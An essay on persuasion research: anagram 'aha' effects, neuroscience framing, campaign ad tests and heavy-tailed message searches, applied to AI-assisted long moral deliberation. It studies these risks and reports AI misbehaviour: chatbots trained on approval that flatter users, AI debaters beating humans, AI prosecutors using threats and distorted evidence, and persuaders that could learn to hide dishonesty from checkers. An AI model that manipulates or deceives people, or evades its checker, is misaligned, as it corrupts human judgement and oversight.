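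The evidence about fonts is much weaker. Nguyen cites studies in which people were more likely to believe statements in a legible font. In a related and more famous experiment from 2007, people solved trick arithmetic problems more accurately when the font was hard to read, supposedly because the difficulty made them think harder. That experiment had only 40 students. In 2015, Andrew Meyer and colleagues pooled it with 16 attempts to repeat it and found no effect.

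That failure matters for Nguyen's account, which says that people think more when they find something difficult. But a student can find a font annoying without being confused about the problem, so the experiments don't rule out his claim about confusion.

### Solving part of a claim

Nguyen has in mind something closer to epiphany than to ease, and experimenters can produce a small epiphany with an anagram. In an example from Indiana Public Media (2021), participants read "ithlium is the lightest of all metals", unscrambled the first word, and judged whether the statement was true. Laukkonen, Kaveladze and colleagues (2020) tested 300 people this way in *The dark side of Eureka*. Participants rated statements as truer when they had solved the anagram, even if the statements were false. The effect was strongest, at 0.63 standard deviations, when they reported an "aha" moment.

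A much larger follow-up, *Irrelevant insights make worldviews ring true* (Laukkonen, Kaveladze and colleagues, 2022), found a smaller effect. It used claims that are hard to prove, such as "Free will is a powerful illusion", with the last word scrambled. In two samples of 1,500 people, those who felt an "aha" rated the claim about 0.9 points higher on a 12-point scale, or roughly a quarter of a standard deviation.

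The "aha" may not have caused the whole difference. The anagram was always a word from the claim, so someone who already thought free will was an illusion might have unscrambled "illusion" more easily, felt a stronger "aha" and rated the claim higher anyway. A second experiment partly avoids this problem by randomly varying when people solved the anagram.

| When people solved the anagram | Average truth rating (1 to 12) |
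|---|---|
| While reading the incomplete claim | 6.94 |
| Ten seconds before seeing the claim | 5.98 |
| After rating the claim (using a word from another claim) | 5.97 |
| After rating all the claims | 5.90 |

Completing a claim therefore seems to make it about one point more believable on average, which earlier agreement can't explain. It's less clear that the feeling of insight causes this. People who solved the anagram ten seconds early had about as many "aha" moments, and those moments didn't affect their ratings. But they also hadn't seen the claim while solving the anagram, so either the delay or the missing claim could explain the lack of effect. The analysis also included only 676 of the 1,564 people recruited, and the exclusions listed in the paper account for fewer than half of the people left out.

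A feeling of insight is usually a good sign that an idea is correct. In the same experiments, people were more likely to have solved an anagram correctly when they felt an "aha". In *Eliciting false insights with semantic priming*, Grimmer and colleagues produced false insights by leading people to expect a word that looked similar to the right answer, but these insights felt weaker than true ones.

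The effect may be stronger when people work on a puzzle for months. Laukkonen and colleagues suggest QAnon as an example, a conspiracy theory whose anonymous source posted vague clues for followers to piece together. Followers who worked out a clue would have had the pleasure of discovering the conclusion themselves. That is a reasonable guess about QAnon's appeal, but we can't tell from a ten-second anagram how much of the movement's success it explains.

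### Brain science and profound nonsense

An argument can also gain appeal from material that only looks like an explanation. In 2008, Deena Weisberg and colleagues gave people descriptions of psychological findings with either a good explanation or a bad one that only restated the finding. Some versions added a sentence about brain scans that was irrelevant to the logic. Among people without training in neuroscience, the sentence raised ratings of the bad explanations by nearly a point on a seven-point scale. They still preferred the good explanations, and the added neuroscience didn't raise experts' ratings.

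Other researchers have repeated the result, but not every version of it. Pictures of brains, which an earlier study had found persuasive, made almost no difference in a large set of experiments by Robert Michael and colleagues in 2013. Emily Hopkins, Weisberg and Jordan Taylor found in 2016 that irrelevant details from a more basic science also made explanations in other fields seem better. People may therefore treat smaller-scale detail as a general sign of a good explanation, because good explanations often include it.

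In 2024, Bennett and McLaughlin combined 60 experiments on neuroscience and found a mild effect. The effect was stronger when people rated how satisfying an explanation was than when they rated how convincing it was or gave verdicts as mock jurors. This gap is a reason for caution about Nguyen's account, which depends on satisfaction leading to acceptance.

In 2015, Gordon Pennycook and colleagues asked people to rate the profundity of meaningless sentences that a computer had assembled from buzzwords, such as "Wholeness quiets infinite phenomena". The average rating was about 2.6 on a scale from 1 (not at all profound) to 5 (very profound). People who did worse on tests of reflective thinking tended to give higher ratings.

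This result is hard to explain with an account based on clarity, because the sentences are so unclear. Sperber has suggested that people sometimes take obscurity as a sign of depth, especially when they trust the speaker. Participants may also have assumed that a researcher wouldn't show them nonsense, and so looked for a meaning. But calling a sentence profound isn't the same as believing it, and it's hard to say what believing this one would involve.

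### Whether people actually stop

Participants in most of these experiments give a rating within seconds, so the results show that irrelevant cues can affect a judgement, but not that these cues make people end an inquiry early, which is the more important part of Nguyen's account.

Valerie Thompson and colleagues came closer to testing Nguyen's claim in 2011. They asked people to give their first answer to a reasoning problem and rate how right it felt, then let them reconsider for as long as they liked. When the answer felt right, people spent less time reconsidering and were less likely to change it. Nguyen would predict this, but the researchers didn't control how right an answer felt, and the problems were short puzzles. A better test would give people a false explanation in either a clear or a muddled form, and count how many other sources they chose to read before making up their minds.

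### Why moral questions are especially exposed

People can learn to distrust a cue if they find out it misled them. Nguyen notes that this is easier in some subjects than others. Engineers with a bad theory of bridges will see their bridges fall down, but a bad theory of justice doesn't fail as obviously. A manipulator would therefore do well to focus on moral questions, or on social and scientific ones that ordinary people can't check.

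Moral arguments can be partly tested. Many depend on facts, such as whether a punishment deters crime. People can also check for consistency by asking whether they would still accept a principle if it worked against them. But consistency is a weak test, since many conflicting moral views are internally consistent. A crude principle may pass more easily than a subtle one, because it has fewer parts that could conflict.

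Experiments offer another partial test, because they can detect influences unrelated to a claim's merit even when researchers don't know whether the claim is true. For example, Laukkonen's 2022 study included the claim "It is useless to pursue justice", which no measurement can prove or disprove. Solving an anagram provides no evidence about justice, so if it changes people's ratings of the claim, something other than the claim's merit must be affecting them.

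The method works only when everyone agrees the influence is irrelevant. A vivid description of a victim's suffering could also change people's minds about a punishment, but they might well disagree about whether it had distracted them or shown them what mattered.

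## Whether stronger search would find arguments that exploit us

If solving an anagram can change how true a claim seems, a search might find influences with much larger effects. The nine cases so far give some idea of what to expect, and the table puts them under the four questions from the start.

| Case | Cue | Who or what searches | Measured gain | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gull chicks | Redness, stripes | Experimenters | 9% to 101% more pecks | Chicks can only peck so fast |
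| Images and games built by algorithms | Visual features, recent rewards | Programs | Target chosen 70% of the time, not 50% | Works poorly on unfamiliar players |
| Engineered foods | Taste, texture, bulk | Manufacturers | About a fifth more calories | Fullness |
| Slot machines | Winning sounds, near misses | Designers and casinos | No single figure; about 4% of players supplied 53% of revenue in one survey | Players' money, legal limits |
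| Headlines | Hints of a good story | Editors and live tests | 2.3% more clicks per negative word | Platforms demote clickbait, and readers may tire of it |
| Ranked feeds | Other people's reactions | Ranking programs and users | About 5 points on some opinions | What people already believe |
| Traditional beliefs | Vividness, apparent success | Retelling and choice | No common measure | Failures that people can see |
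| Chatbots trained on approval | Agreement, encouragement | Training on ratings | 1 point on a 7-point scale of being in the right | A second opinion |
| Arguments trained to persuade | Number of claims | Instructions, training, choice among replies | 13.9 points, against 9.7 for coached debaters | Fading over months |

The units differ too much for an exact ranking, but most of the gains are modest. Slot machines stand out because a small minority of players lose so much.

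People can check and answer an argument, which they can't do with a rod or a near miss. A persuader also usually needs the effect to last. A publisher gets its click within a second, but a campaign that wins a voter over in June gains nothing if the voter has changed back by November.

### Reasons to expect exploits

Every kind of response in the table has turned out to have exploits, so it would be odd if agreement with an argument had none. But people seldom write about searches that found nothing, and some of these cases are famous because the search worked, so the record is weaker evidence than it looks. It also supports only the weak reading, since most of the exploits were easy to resist.

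Careful thought may protect people less than they hope, because they check an argument with the same judgement that it got past the first time. Suppose half of all bad arguments have obvious flaws, which a reader misses 10% of the time, and half have subtle flaws, which she misses 90% of the time. Her first reading catches half of the bad arguments. Of those she misses, 90% have subtle flaws, so a second reading catches only 18% of them. A friend with different blind spots could still catch half of the arguments she missed the first time. A search that selects arguments for how well they win agreement makes the problem worse, because it keeps the ones whose flaws most readers miss.

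Machines can also search much faster than people who trade stories, and they can adapt to one listener. On the Effective Altruism Forum, the pseudonymous trevor1 claimed that a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any person, could write a text of 50 to 200 words that would convince over 30% of people that wild animal welfare is really important. If a writer has ten sensible choices for each word, there are 10⁵⁰ possible 50-word messages, and people have tried almost none of them. Enquist and Arak's networks had hidden preferences for much the same reason.

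One commenter thought that a single text for everyone couldn't do much better than the most influential tweets, but that a text written for one person could make them change their whole life. Another replied that even a superintelligence would have limited time to search and an imperfect model of its target. The little evidence we have favours the second commenter, since personal information added very little in the 2025 experiments on AI persuasion. But a system that had talked to someone every day for a year would know far more about them.

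### Vigilant listeners and stubborn voters

Hugo Mercier, who worked on the bloodletting study, argues in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) that people are much harder to fool than we usually assume. If speakers often misled their listeners, people would stop listening, so evolution should have made us vigilant. We compare a claim with what we already believe, weigh the reasons for it, and keep track of who has been right before. When we can't do any of this, Mercier thinks we reject the message by default, which would explain why attempts at brainwashing mostly fail. He adds that many of the false beliefs people pick up have little effect on how they act.

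This is a good reason to doubt that crude manipulation would work, but a weaker reason to doubt that a convincing imitation of good reasoning would. Mercier argues that vigilant people accept claims backed by good reasons, and they have to judge those reasons by cues. Hackenburg and colleagues compared 13 groups of human and AI persuaders in 2026. The number of checkable claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, while the number of *accurate* claims accounted for only 75%. AI's lead over people was also larger among listeners who knew less about the issue, which suggests that knowledge offers some protection.

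American elections provide the best evidence that people are hard to persuade. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) combined 40 existing field experiments with nine new ones. The experiments covered mail, phone calls, canvassing and, to a lesser extent, advertising. The paper's best estimate is that these methods have zero effect on which candidate people choose in a general election. Contact many months before the election often had an initial effect, but it faded before election day.

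Kalla and Broockman suggest that the effect is small because, by the end of a campaign, voters have heard the arguments they care about and most follow their party. Another common explanation for small effects is that rival campaigns cancel each other out, but that can't explain this result, because rivals didn't know which voters the researchers had left alone.

That explanation also limits how far the result applies to other ideas. The same analysis found meaningful effects in primaries and ballot measures, where voters have no party label to follow. A new idea in ethics probably has more in common with a ballot measure than with a contest between a Democrat and a Republican. An average effect of zero also doesn't show that every message fails. Some general election campaigns succeeded by running early experiments to find persuadable voters and then concentrating on them. Searching over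 voters, rather than messages, seems to have helped these campaigns.

Later evidence is less discouraging for persuaders. Grossmann introduces *When information about candidates persuades voters*, an interview with Kalla about a newer study, by saying that voters do learn from campaign messages and are willing to shift their votes in response. In the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, 48% of people who had opposed a policy supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to human persuaders. People may be easier to persuade than Mercier suggests, but lasting changes may be hard to produce, since most of the AI's effect faded within months.

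### Rebuttals, old ideas and refusal

Most persuasion experiments give the listener only one side, whereas in public life opponents respond. Kalla and Broockman cite research in which hearing both sides of a debate weakened framing effects and often eliminated them.

But hearing both sides doesn't protect people if one side has better arguments. Blumenau and Lauderdale (2022), in *The Variable Persuasiveness of Political Rhetoric*, wrote or adapted 336 short arguments about 12 British policy issues and asked people which of two was more persuasive. They then showed new participants one paragraph for a policy and one against it. Some saw the strongest arguments for the policy and the weakest against, and others saw the reverse. Support differed between the two groups by more than 10 points on six of the 12 issues, and by 19 points for a tax on sugar. A rebuttal therefore protects people only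 if it is roughly as persuasive as the argument it answers, and a side with a much better search could find arguments its rivals can't match.

Another objection is that culture has searched for persuasive ideas for thousands of years, so the easy exploits may already be in use. A commenter made a similar argument to trevor1, that millions of people already compete to write persuasive short messages. trevor1 agreed that this did much to refute the original claim.

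If people have already found the easy exploits through culture, we have a reason to expect less from further search, but it also means that such exploits exist and that people already believe some of them. People have also mostly tried ideas that listeners can remember and repeat. An AI that makes 37 claims in a conversation doesn't need its listener to remember more than a few of them, so people may have barely explored that kind of argument in thousands of years of storytelling.

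People can also refuse to accept an argument when they can't find a flaw in it. The blogger Scott Alexander defends this in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*. A friend had complained that people lack the basic skill of believing valid arguments. Alexander agreed at first, then decided such a skill would be a terrible idea. He expected he could out-argue most uneducated people whether or not he was right, so they would be unwise to believe whatever he seemed to prove.

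An apparently flawless argument is weaker evidence when it comes from a better persuader. Suppose a surprising conclusion has a 10% chance of being true, and an ordinary speaker can find an argument that the listener can't fault for 80% of true conclusions and 20% of false ones. Hearing such an argument should raise the listener's estimate to about 31%. If a brilliant speaker can find one for 95% of true conclusions and 90% of false ones, the estimate should rise only to about 10.5%.

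People who refuse all such arguments lose some good ones, just as suspicious host birds lose some of their own chicks, and they still have to decide whom to trust. A manipulator could exploit that trust, since Blumenau and Lauderdale found that appeals to authority were among the most persuasive kinds of argument they tested. People are also most likely to refuse when a conclusion looks strange, so a patient persuader could avoid refusal by leading them to it in small steps.

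### How much better the best message can be

How much these defences matter depends partly on how much messages differ in persuasiveness. If the best message a search could find is only slightly more persuasive than an average one, stronger search isn't much of a threat.

*How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) draws on unusually good data from tests of 617 video ads for Democratic candidates or against Republican ones. American campaigns had hired the company Swayable to run the tests, on over 500,000 people in total. Participants watched either an ad or an unrelated public service video, then said how likely they were to vote for a candidate. The researchers had every test that met their criteria, so campaigns couldn't hide ads that failed.

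Measured effects differ partly by luck, and the researchers had to separate this from real differences between ads. In simplified form,

variance of measured effects = variance of true effects + variance from sampling error

They estimated the last term from the data and used it to calculate the spread (standard deviation) of the true effects. The next table gives their results in percentage points. Its last two columns assume that the true effects follow a bell curve, so the best of 1,000 ads is on average 3.24 spreads above the mean, as in the small model at the start, and the best of a million is on average 4.86 spreads above it.

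| Elections | Average effect | Spread of true effects | Best of 1,000 | Best of a million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018, all offices | 2.27 | 1.42 | 6.9 | 9.2 |
| 2020, below president | 1.18 | 0.47 | 2.7 | 3.5 |
| 2020, president | 0.85 | 0.34 | 2.0 | 2.5 |

*Errata for How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* corrected the 2018 spread given in the article's text from 1.5 points to 1.4. The correction makes little difference here. With a spread of 1.5, the best of 1,000 ads would beat the average by 4.9 points instead of 4.6, and the best of a million by 7.3 instead of 6.9.

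Under a bell curve, searching a thousand times harder adds only about 2 points, even with the largest spread in the table. Each further thousandfold increase adds less. If culture has already tried a billion messages, a machine that tried a trillion would gain about 1.5 more points.

A real search would do worse because it would have to rely on estimates of each ad's effect. If the errors in those estimates had a standard deviation of 2 points, then with the 2018 spread, the ad that scored best out of 1,000 would be only about 2.7 points better than average, because much of its score would be luck. Testing 1,000 ads on 500 people each would also take half a million people, about as many as in the whole archive.

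Written arguments may vary a little more than ads in how well they persuade. Blumenau and Lauderdale had 14 arguments on each side of an issue, and their second experiment used the three strongest and the three weakest. If argument strength follows a bell curve, these groups average about 1.27 standard deviations above and below the mean. Switching one side from its weakest to its strongest arguments, and the other from its strongest to its weakest, changes the balance by about 5.1 standard deviations. If a paragraph's effect is the average of its arguments' effects, a 10-point difference in support implies a standard deviation of about 2 points. The best of a million arguments would then beat the average by nearly 10 points. This estimate is rough, but it is much closer to the weak conclusion than to the strong one.

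Small differences can still decide elections. In simulations by Hewitt and colleagues, a campaign with a media budget of $1 million gained 1,581 votes by testing its ads, and one with $5 million gained 15,197. The researchers assumed that untested advertising wins one vote per $200, so testing increased the votes won by about 32% and 61%. Richer campaigns benefit more because they can afford more tests and then show the winning ad to more people.

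These simulations assume that ads keep their relative strength outside surveys, which is hard to test. Their absolute effects are much smaller in the field. The researchers estimated that the effect in surveys is about 100 times larger, and the errata did not change that ratio.

### Where the bell curve could mislead

Two sets of messages can have the same spread but very different extremes. Hewitt and colleagues estimated the spread but didn't test for a heavy tail. If the effects followed a standard heavy-tailed distribution (Student's *t* with three degrees of freedom) instead of a bell curve, with the same 2018 spread of 1.42 points, the best of 1,000 messages would typically beat the average by about 9.5 points and the best of a million by about 96. People's answers can't always move that far on a scale of 0 to 100, but a message like that would come close to the strong conclusion.

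The 2020 data are somewhat reassuring, because the 481 ads probably didn't include one with a true effect 20 points above average. A single ad that strong would by itself have raised the spread among the 292 presidential ads to about 1.2, but the upper end of the 95% confidence interval is 0.50. Similar arithmetic makes such an ad unlikely among the 189 ads for lower offices. If one ad in 100 were that strong, the chance of finding none among 481 would be less than 1%. If only one in 1,000 were, the chance would be 62%. If it were one in a million, a set of 481 ads would almost certainly contain none, while a set of a million would have a 63% chance of containing at least one.

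Present data can therefore provide strong evidence against common super-persuasive ads, but not against rare ones. The data also come from the kinds of ad that campaigns already make, and a new kind of message could be more persuasive even if the effects of existing ads have no heavy tail.

This has arguably happened once already. In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the persuasiveness of human persuaders within the same group had a standard deviation of only about 0.7 points. If persuasiveness followed a bell curve, a debater as persuasive as the AI would be 8 standard deviations above the average debater, which is practically impossible. Anyone extrapolating from human persuaders alone would have ruled out such a persuasive AI, but it reached that level by writing longer messages faster. Even so, its effect was only about 14 points.

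A guided search could also reach combinations that random sampling would almost never produce. Suppose a message involves 100 yes-or-no choices, each of which adds or subtracts 0.142 points. The scores of random messages would roughly follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.42 points. The message with every choice right would score 14.2 points above average, and only about one random message in 10³⁰ would match it. A searcher could find it without trying every combination, by using large experiments to measure the effect of each choice and then combining the best ones. Ponce's search for images that excite a neuron succeeded in a similar way.

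This shortcut works only if the choices have consistent effects, and the evidence so far suggests that many don't. Hewitt and colleagues checked whether features such as an ad's tone, messenger or use of facts worked in more than one kind of election. Only one of the 39 checks gave a consistent, statistically significant result. Pushier ads made people view the candidate more favourably in both sets of 2020 races, but had no consistent effect on vote choice. Blumenau and Lauderdale likewise found that arguments of the same type varied much more in strength than the averages for different types did. A comparison with another country could be among the strongest arguments on one issue and among the weakest on another.

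A program might still find patterns that researchers didn't think to look for. The scorer that helped choose the AI's replies in 2025 did this to some extent, but it added at most a few points.

A better test for a heavy tail would use such a program to screen a million messages and then try the most promising ones on large groups of people. If the screening were accurate, the best message would beat the runner-up by only about 0.3 points under the bell curve, but typically by about 20 points under the heavy-tailed curve above. An inaccurate program would make this difference harder to detect and might discard the best message. Researchers would also need to question people again months later, because a message with a 20-point advantage that lasts only an afternoon is much less worrying than one people still believe after hearing the reply.

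## What the cases suggest for long deliberation helped by AI

Most persuasion experiments end after one conversation, but some philosophers have proposed a discussion lasting thousands of years to decide what civilization should aim for. Toby Ord called it the Long Reflection in *The Precipice* (2020), in a passage quoted in *For A Deep Reflection*. He argued that once humanity is safe from extinction and similar disasters, it can take its time to work out what it truly wants. Some later choices, such as how to settle other star systems, may be irreversible. EA Forum's *Long reflection* lists proposed lengths from centuries to millions of years.

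In interviews collected in *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020), the moral philosopher William MacAskill imagined perhaps ten billion people debating for 10,000 years. If humanity lasts a billion years, that is equivalent to about seven hours in an 80-year life. His main reason for such a long debate is that even careful thinkers make terrible moral mistakes. Aristotle was brilliant and took ethics seriously, yet he defended slavery because he thought some people couldn't have good lives without it. MacAskill thinks we are probably making mistakes just as bad.

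He would like AI systems to help by doing moral philosophy, offering arguments and perhaps creating new experiences to learn from, while people make the judgements, at least at first. He thinks it would be reckless to tell an AI to find out what is right and then do it. But if AI supplies the arguments and people judge them, the process can easily become a search for arguments that people rate highly.

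### How a helpful AI could mislead people

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI and philosophy, has argued that this could happen even if the AI is sincerely trying to help. By trying to find out what people want most, it could in effect search for inputs that lead them to wrong value judgments, much as a program searches for patterns that make an image classifier mistake an elephant for a clock. It might also give people moral arguments that are wrong but extremely persuasive, simply because they asked for them.

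Dai thinks deliberate manipulation would be easier than defending against it. A manipulator can check whether the target has accepted a new value, but a defender has to distinguish manipulation from useful information, and nobody has a simple measure of the difference.

Another AI researcher replied that explicit reasoning should help people notice when an argument is misleading. Dai agreed that reasoning and intuition can check each other, but pointed out that both can be wrong in the same direction. He thinks this protection often works against other people but probably wouldn't work against a much more powerful optimizer. The experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues don't settle this, because their AI was more persuasive than elite debaters but far from irresistible.

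Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, made the milder prediction that persuasion tools and defences against them would both improve gradually, leaving societies somewhat worse at reasoning together. He also expected ideological groups to use the tools to keep members and recruit new ones, which could leave fewer but more powerful ideologies. People engaged in a long reflection would then have fewer independent views to draw on.

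The philosopher Joe Carlsmith raised a more basic problem. On one popular view, you should value whatever an idealized version of you would value after learning and thinking more. But it can be hard to say which ways of changing a person's mind are improvements and which are brainwashing. Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods or logical errors but reliably turns altruists into egoists. An altruist who hasn't read the novel might call this change brainwashing, but would call it an insight after reading it.

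One possible test is whether the same method could have persuaded people of anything. This would rule out a pattern of pixels that makes people believe whatever message comes with it. But it would also rule out attachment to a home town, since people would have become attached to a different town if they had grown up there, and we don't usually call that brainwashing. And it wouldn't rule out the novel, because the novel works through its content.

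The definition of merit used so far is what a good judge with enough time would value. The novel also complicates this definition, because an argument about values can change people's idea of a good judge.

### Why small biases could add up

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), which MacAskill wrote with Fin Moorhouse, compares moral reflection to a walk. Two people who start together will still be close after each walks 10 metres, but after 100 miles even a slight difference in direction will leave them far apart. AI could make reflection far longer, since each person might be able to run billions of simulated reflections, each lasting millions of years.

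A small change to the formula for retold stories shows what a slight bias would do over such a distance. Let x be the distance between a group's view and the view that sound reasoning would have reached, assuming there is one. After each round of discussion,

new x = (1 − k) · x + b + error

where b is a small, constant push towards whatever appeals to people, and k is now the strength of correction by the world. Suppose the random errors have a standard deviation of 1 and b is only 0.05, which nobody would notice in a single round.

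| Rounds | Shift from bias, k = 0.1 | Shift from bias, k = 0 | Typical random error, k = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.5 | 5 | 10 |
| 400 | 0.5 | 20 | 20 |
| 10,000 | 0.5 | 500 | 100 |

Even weak correction keeps the bias harmless. Without correction, the bias eventually matters more than the random errors, because it accumulates while they partly cancel out. Questions of value get almost no correction, because we get so little feedback from the world on them.

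The bias might not stay constant, though. People could learn to distrust a certain kind of argument, or their views could settle at an attractor. Forethought mentions a more worrying possibility, that some ideas might be "epistemic black holes", so potent that most people who merely considered them would adopt them and then be unable to give them up. None of the persuasion experiments found anything like this, but a theory that treats all criticism as confirmation is at least hard to give up.

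### Waiting before deciding

Britain's speed limit on online slots slows players' losses, but players can make up for it by playing longer, and the limit's overall effect is still unclear. Waiting looks more promising as protection against persuasive arguments. In the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, about 85% of the AI's effect on political views had faded within five to ten months, so a group that waited that long before voting might avoid most of it.

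A waiting period works only if nobody keeps repeating the argument during it. Sound arguments would also have to stay persuasive longer than unsound ones, which the experiments didn't test. People forget good reasons too, and if they reread the argument just before voting, some of its appeal may return. Bloodletting was a main treatment for centuries, so time alone evidently doesn't expose a mistake. The wait is most useful if people spend it looking for flaws.

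A recent proposal would ask people to agree to such a wait in stages. In a January 2026 essay for Forethought, MacAskill describes viatopia, his term for a halfway stage from which society is heading towards a future close to the best possible one, even if nobody can yet describe that future. *why viatopia is important* describes one way to get there, a global constitutional convention that people would repeatedly extend as they noticed more questions worth considering. Governments might accept each short extension more readily than a single delay of 10,000 years for philosophy.

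Delay also has to be safe. A country that waits may lose power to one that doesn't, and preventing this might require the decisions people wanted to postpone. For example, a world government strong enough to stop anyone from acting early would probably also strongly influence whose values won. A similar objection to treating safety and reflection as separate stages appears on the EA Forum.

### Asking what people would endorse on reflection

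When Milli and colleagues simulated a feed based on what users said they wanted to see, it contained less anger than Twitter's, but attacks on the other political side were about as common. In a long deliberation, arguments could likewise be judged by whether people still endorsed them after hearing the best reply, instead of by how convincing they seemed at first.

Long deliberation only works if the argument hasn't changed the standards people use to judge it. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people preferred the flattering chatbot and called it objective about as often as they did the critical one. Readers of Carlsmith's novel would also endorse its effect on them, however long they thought about it.

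People could partly avoid this problem by deciding in advance which kinds of influence they trust. Someone might let her values change in response to new facts or conversations with the people affected, but not in response to months of praise from a chatbot. One reader of Carlsmith's essay suggested improving oneself in small steps, with each version approving the next. Small steps are easier to judge, but the bias in the formula also builds up in steps too small to notice.

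The original person could have a veto over the final view, but this might block real progress. Forethought gives the example of explaining the importance of online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BC, who might reject the idea only because he lacked the concepts to understand it.

### Penalizing false claims

Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments greatly weakened its promotion of conspiracy theories but barely affected its ability to debunk them. Penalties also reduced dishonesty in Wei's prosecutors, though they curbed pressure and threats more than they curbed distorted evidence.

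These methods would help with moral arguments to the extent that the mistakes are factual. Aristotle's defence of slavery depended partly on a claim about what good lives require, which people can investigate. But Carlsmith's novel has no factual errors for a fact-checker to find. If an AI were still rewarded for winning agreement, a rule against false claims might also lead it to rely more on selective examples, misleading comparisons and framing.

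The checker would have to be independent of the persuader, too, or the persuader could learn to hide its dishonesty from it.

### Comparing separate groups

In several of the cases, a second opinion helped people notice errors. Allan Brooks stopped believing in his mathematical theory after asking a different chatbot about it. Meta's researchers found, using a second scoring program, that their later rounds of revision were making advertising texts worse. In a long reflection, separate groups could check each other by thinking independently and then comparing their conclusions.

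Agreement among several groups would be good evidence only if the groups didn't share the same weaknesses. Suppose a bad argument has a 20% chance of convincing any one group. If five groups judge it independently, the chance that it convinces all of them is about 0.03%. But if 10% of bad arguments exploit a weakness that everyone shares, at least 10% of them will convince all five groups, and adding another fifty groups won't bring that share below 10%.

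Many unrelated societies made the mistake of bloodletting, and experiments by Miton and colleagues suggest that the idea appealed to something people have in common. AI advisers could share even more weaknesses than people do. In an experiment by Veerabadran and colleagues, faint patterns designed to fool some image classifiers usually fooled another network too, but they barely affected people. Groups that consult similar chatbots may therefore be much less independent of each other than they look.

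Comparing groups' conclusions also doesn't remove a bias they share. In the example without correction, the average view of 100 groups after 400 rounds would have a random error of about 2, but the shared bias would still put it off by 20. MacAskill hopes that well-informed people with enough time would converge on the right moral view if there is one, but they might instead converge on a wrong view that appeals to all of them.

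It would help to give the groups different traditions and different kinds of AI adviser, and to keep them apart at first. They could then exchange their most successful arguments. An argument that convinces only the group it was developed for deserves suspicion, because Dezfouli's adversary worked best on the kind of player it had trained on. But the argument might still be right, since one group can notice something the others have missed.

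The groups wouldn't have to agree on everything. Forethought describes a compromise in which people with common-sense values shape the Milky Way while a smaller group of utilitarians gets the other reachable galaxies. Dividing resources would keep one bad argument from determining the whole future, although it wouldn't protect anyone living under the group that accepted the argument.

### Good ideas that a filter would block

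The case against slavery must once have seemed like a radical idea that threatened the social order. Anyone who proposes a filter against compelling new moral ideas should explain how it would have let that one through.

Some of the remedies would have worked fairly well for the case against slavery, which didn't depend on invented facts and kept its force for generations. But a required delay would have left people enslaved for longer. Asking for people's considered views would have helped only if enslaved people had been included. Comparing societies could have given the wrong answer, because many accepted slavery. Later agreement wasn't independent, since many countries abolished slavery under British pressure, as Forethought points out.

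Distrusting ideas because they are appealing would also have misled people. *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, which examines the belief that AI ought to replace humanity, warns people not to mistake progress in persuasion for progress in moral philosophy. It advises them to pause when an idea neatly resolves a painful conflict and makes them the hero. This is sensible advice about when to examine an idea more closely, but opponents of slavery, who were right, could also see themselves as heroes.

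Intuition isn't a reliable filter either. One of Dai's readers argued that it protects people from mistaken conclusions reached through reflection. Someone may conclude from a grand theory that killing a whole class of people will bring a golden age, but still feel that it's wrong. Dai replied that instincts learned in a narrow range of situations can't guide us in very different ones, such as deciding whether we may switch off a computer game in which seemingly sentient creatures have evolved. For much of history, many people also felt instinctively that slavery was acceptable.

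A filter can improve the average quality of the ideas people accept and still do a lot of harm. Suppose 20 out of 100 compelling new moral ideas are right, and a filter blocks 90% of the wrong ones and half of the right ones. It lets through 8 wrong ideas and 10 right ones, so the share that are right rises from 20% to 56%. But it also blocks 10 right ideas, and if one of them is the case against slavery, the harm is enormous.

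The loss may be especially serious for beings who can't speak for themselves. Forethought notes that much past progress came from mistreated groups that protested, organized and went on strike. Chickens can't do that, and designers could make digital minds that never complain. Both depend much more on people to argue for them, so a strict filter on arguments could leave their interests almost unrepresented.

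The strictest checks therefore make most sense for choices that people can't reverse. A society that wrongly rejects a good idea can reconsider later, although the victims suffer in the meantime. But if it settles the galaxy because of a bad argument, nobody may be able to undo the mistake. Ending slavery didn't require an irreversible choice, so a rule that applied only to such choices wouldn't have blocked it. But opponents of a reform would have a reason to call it irreversible, and somebody would have to decide whether they were right.
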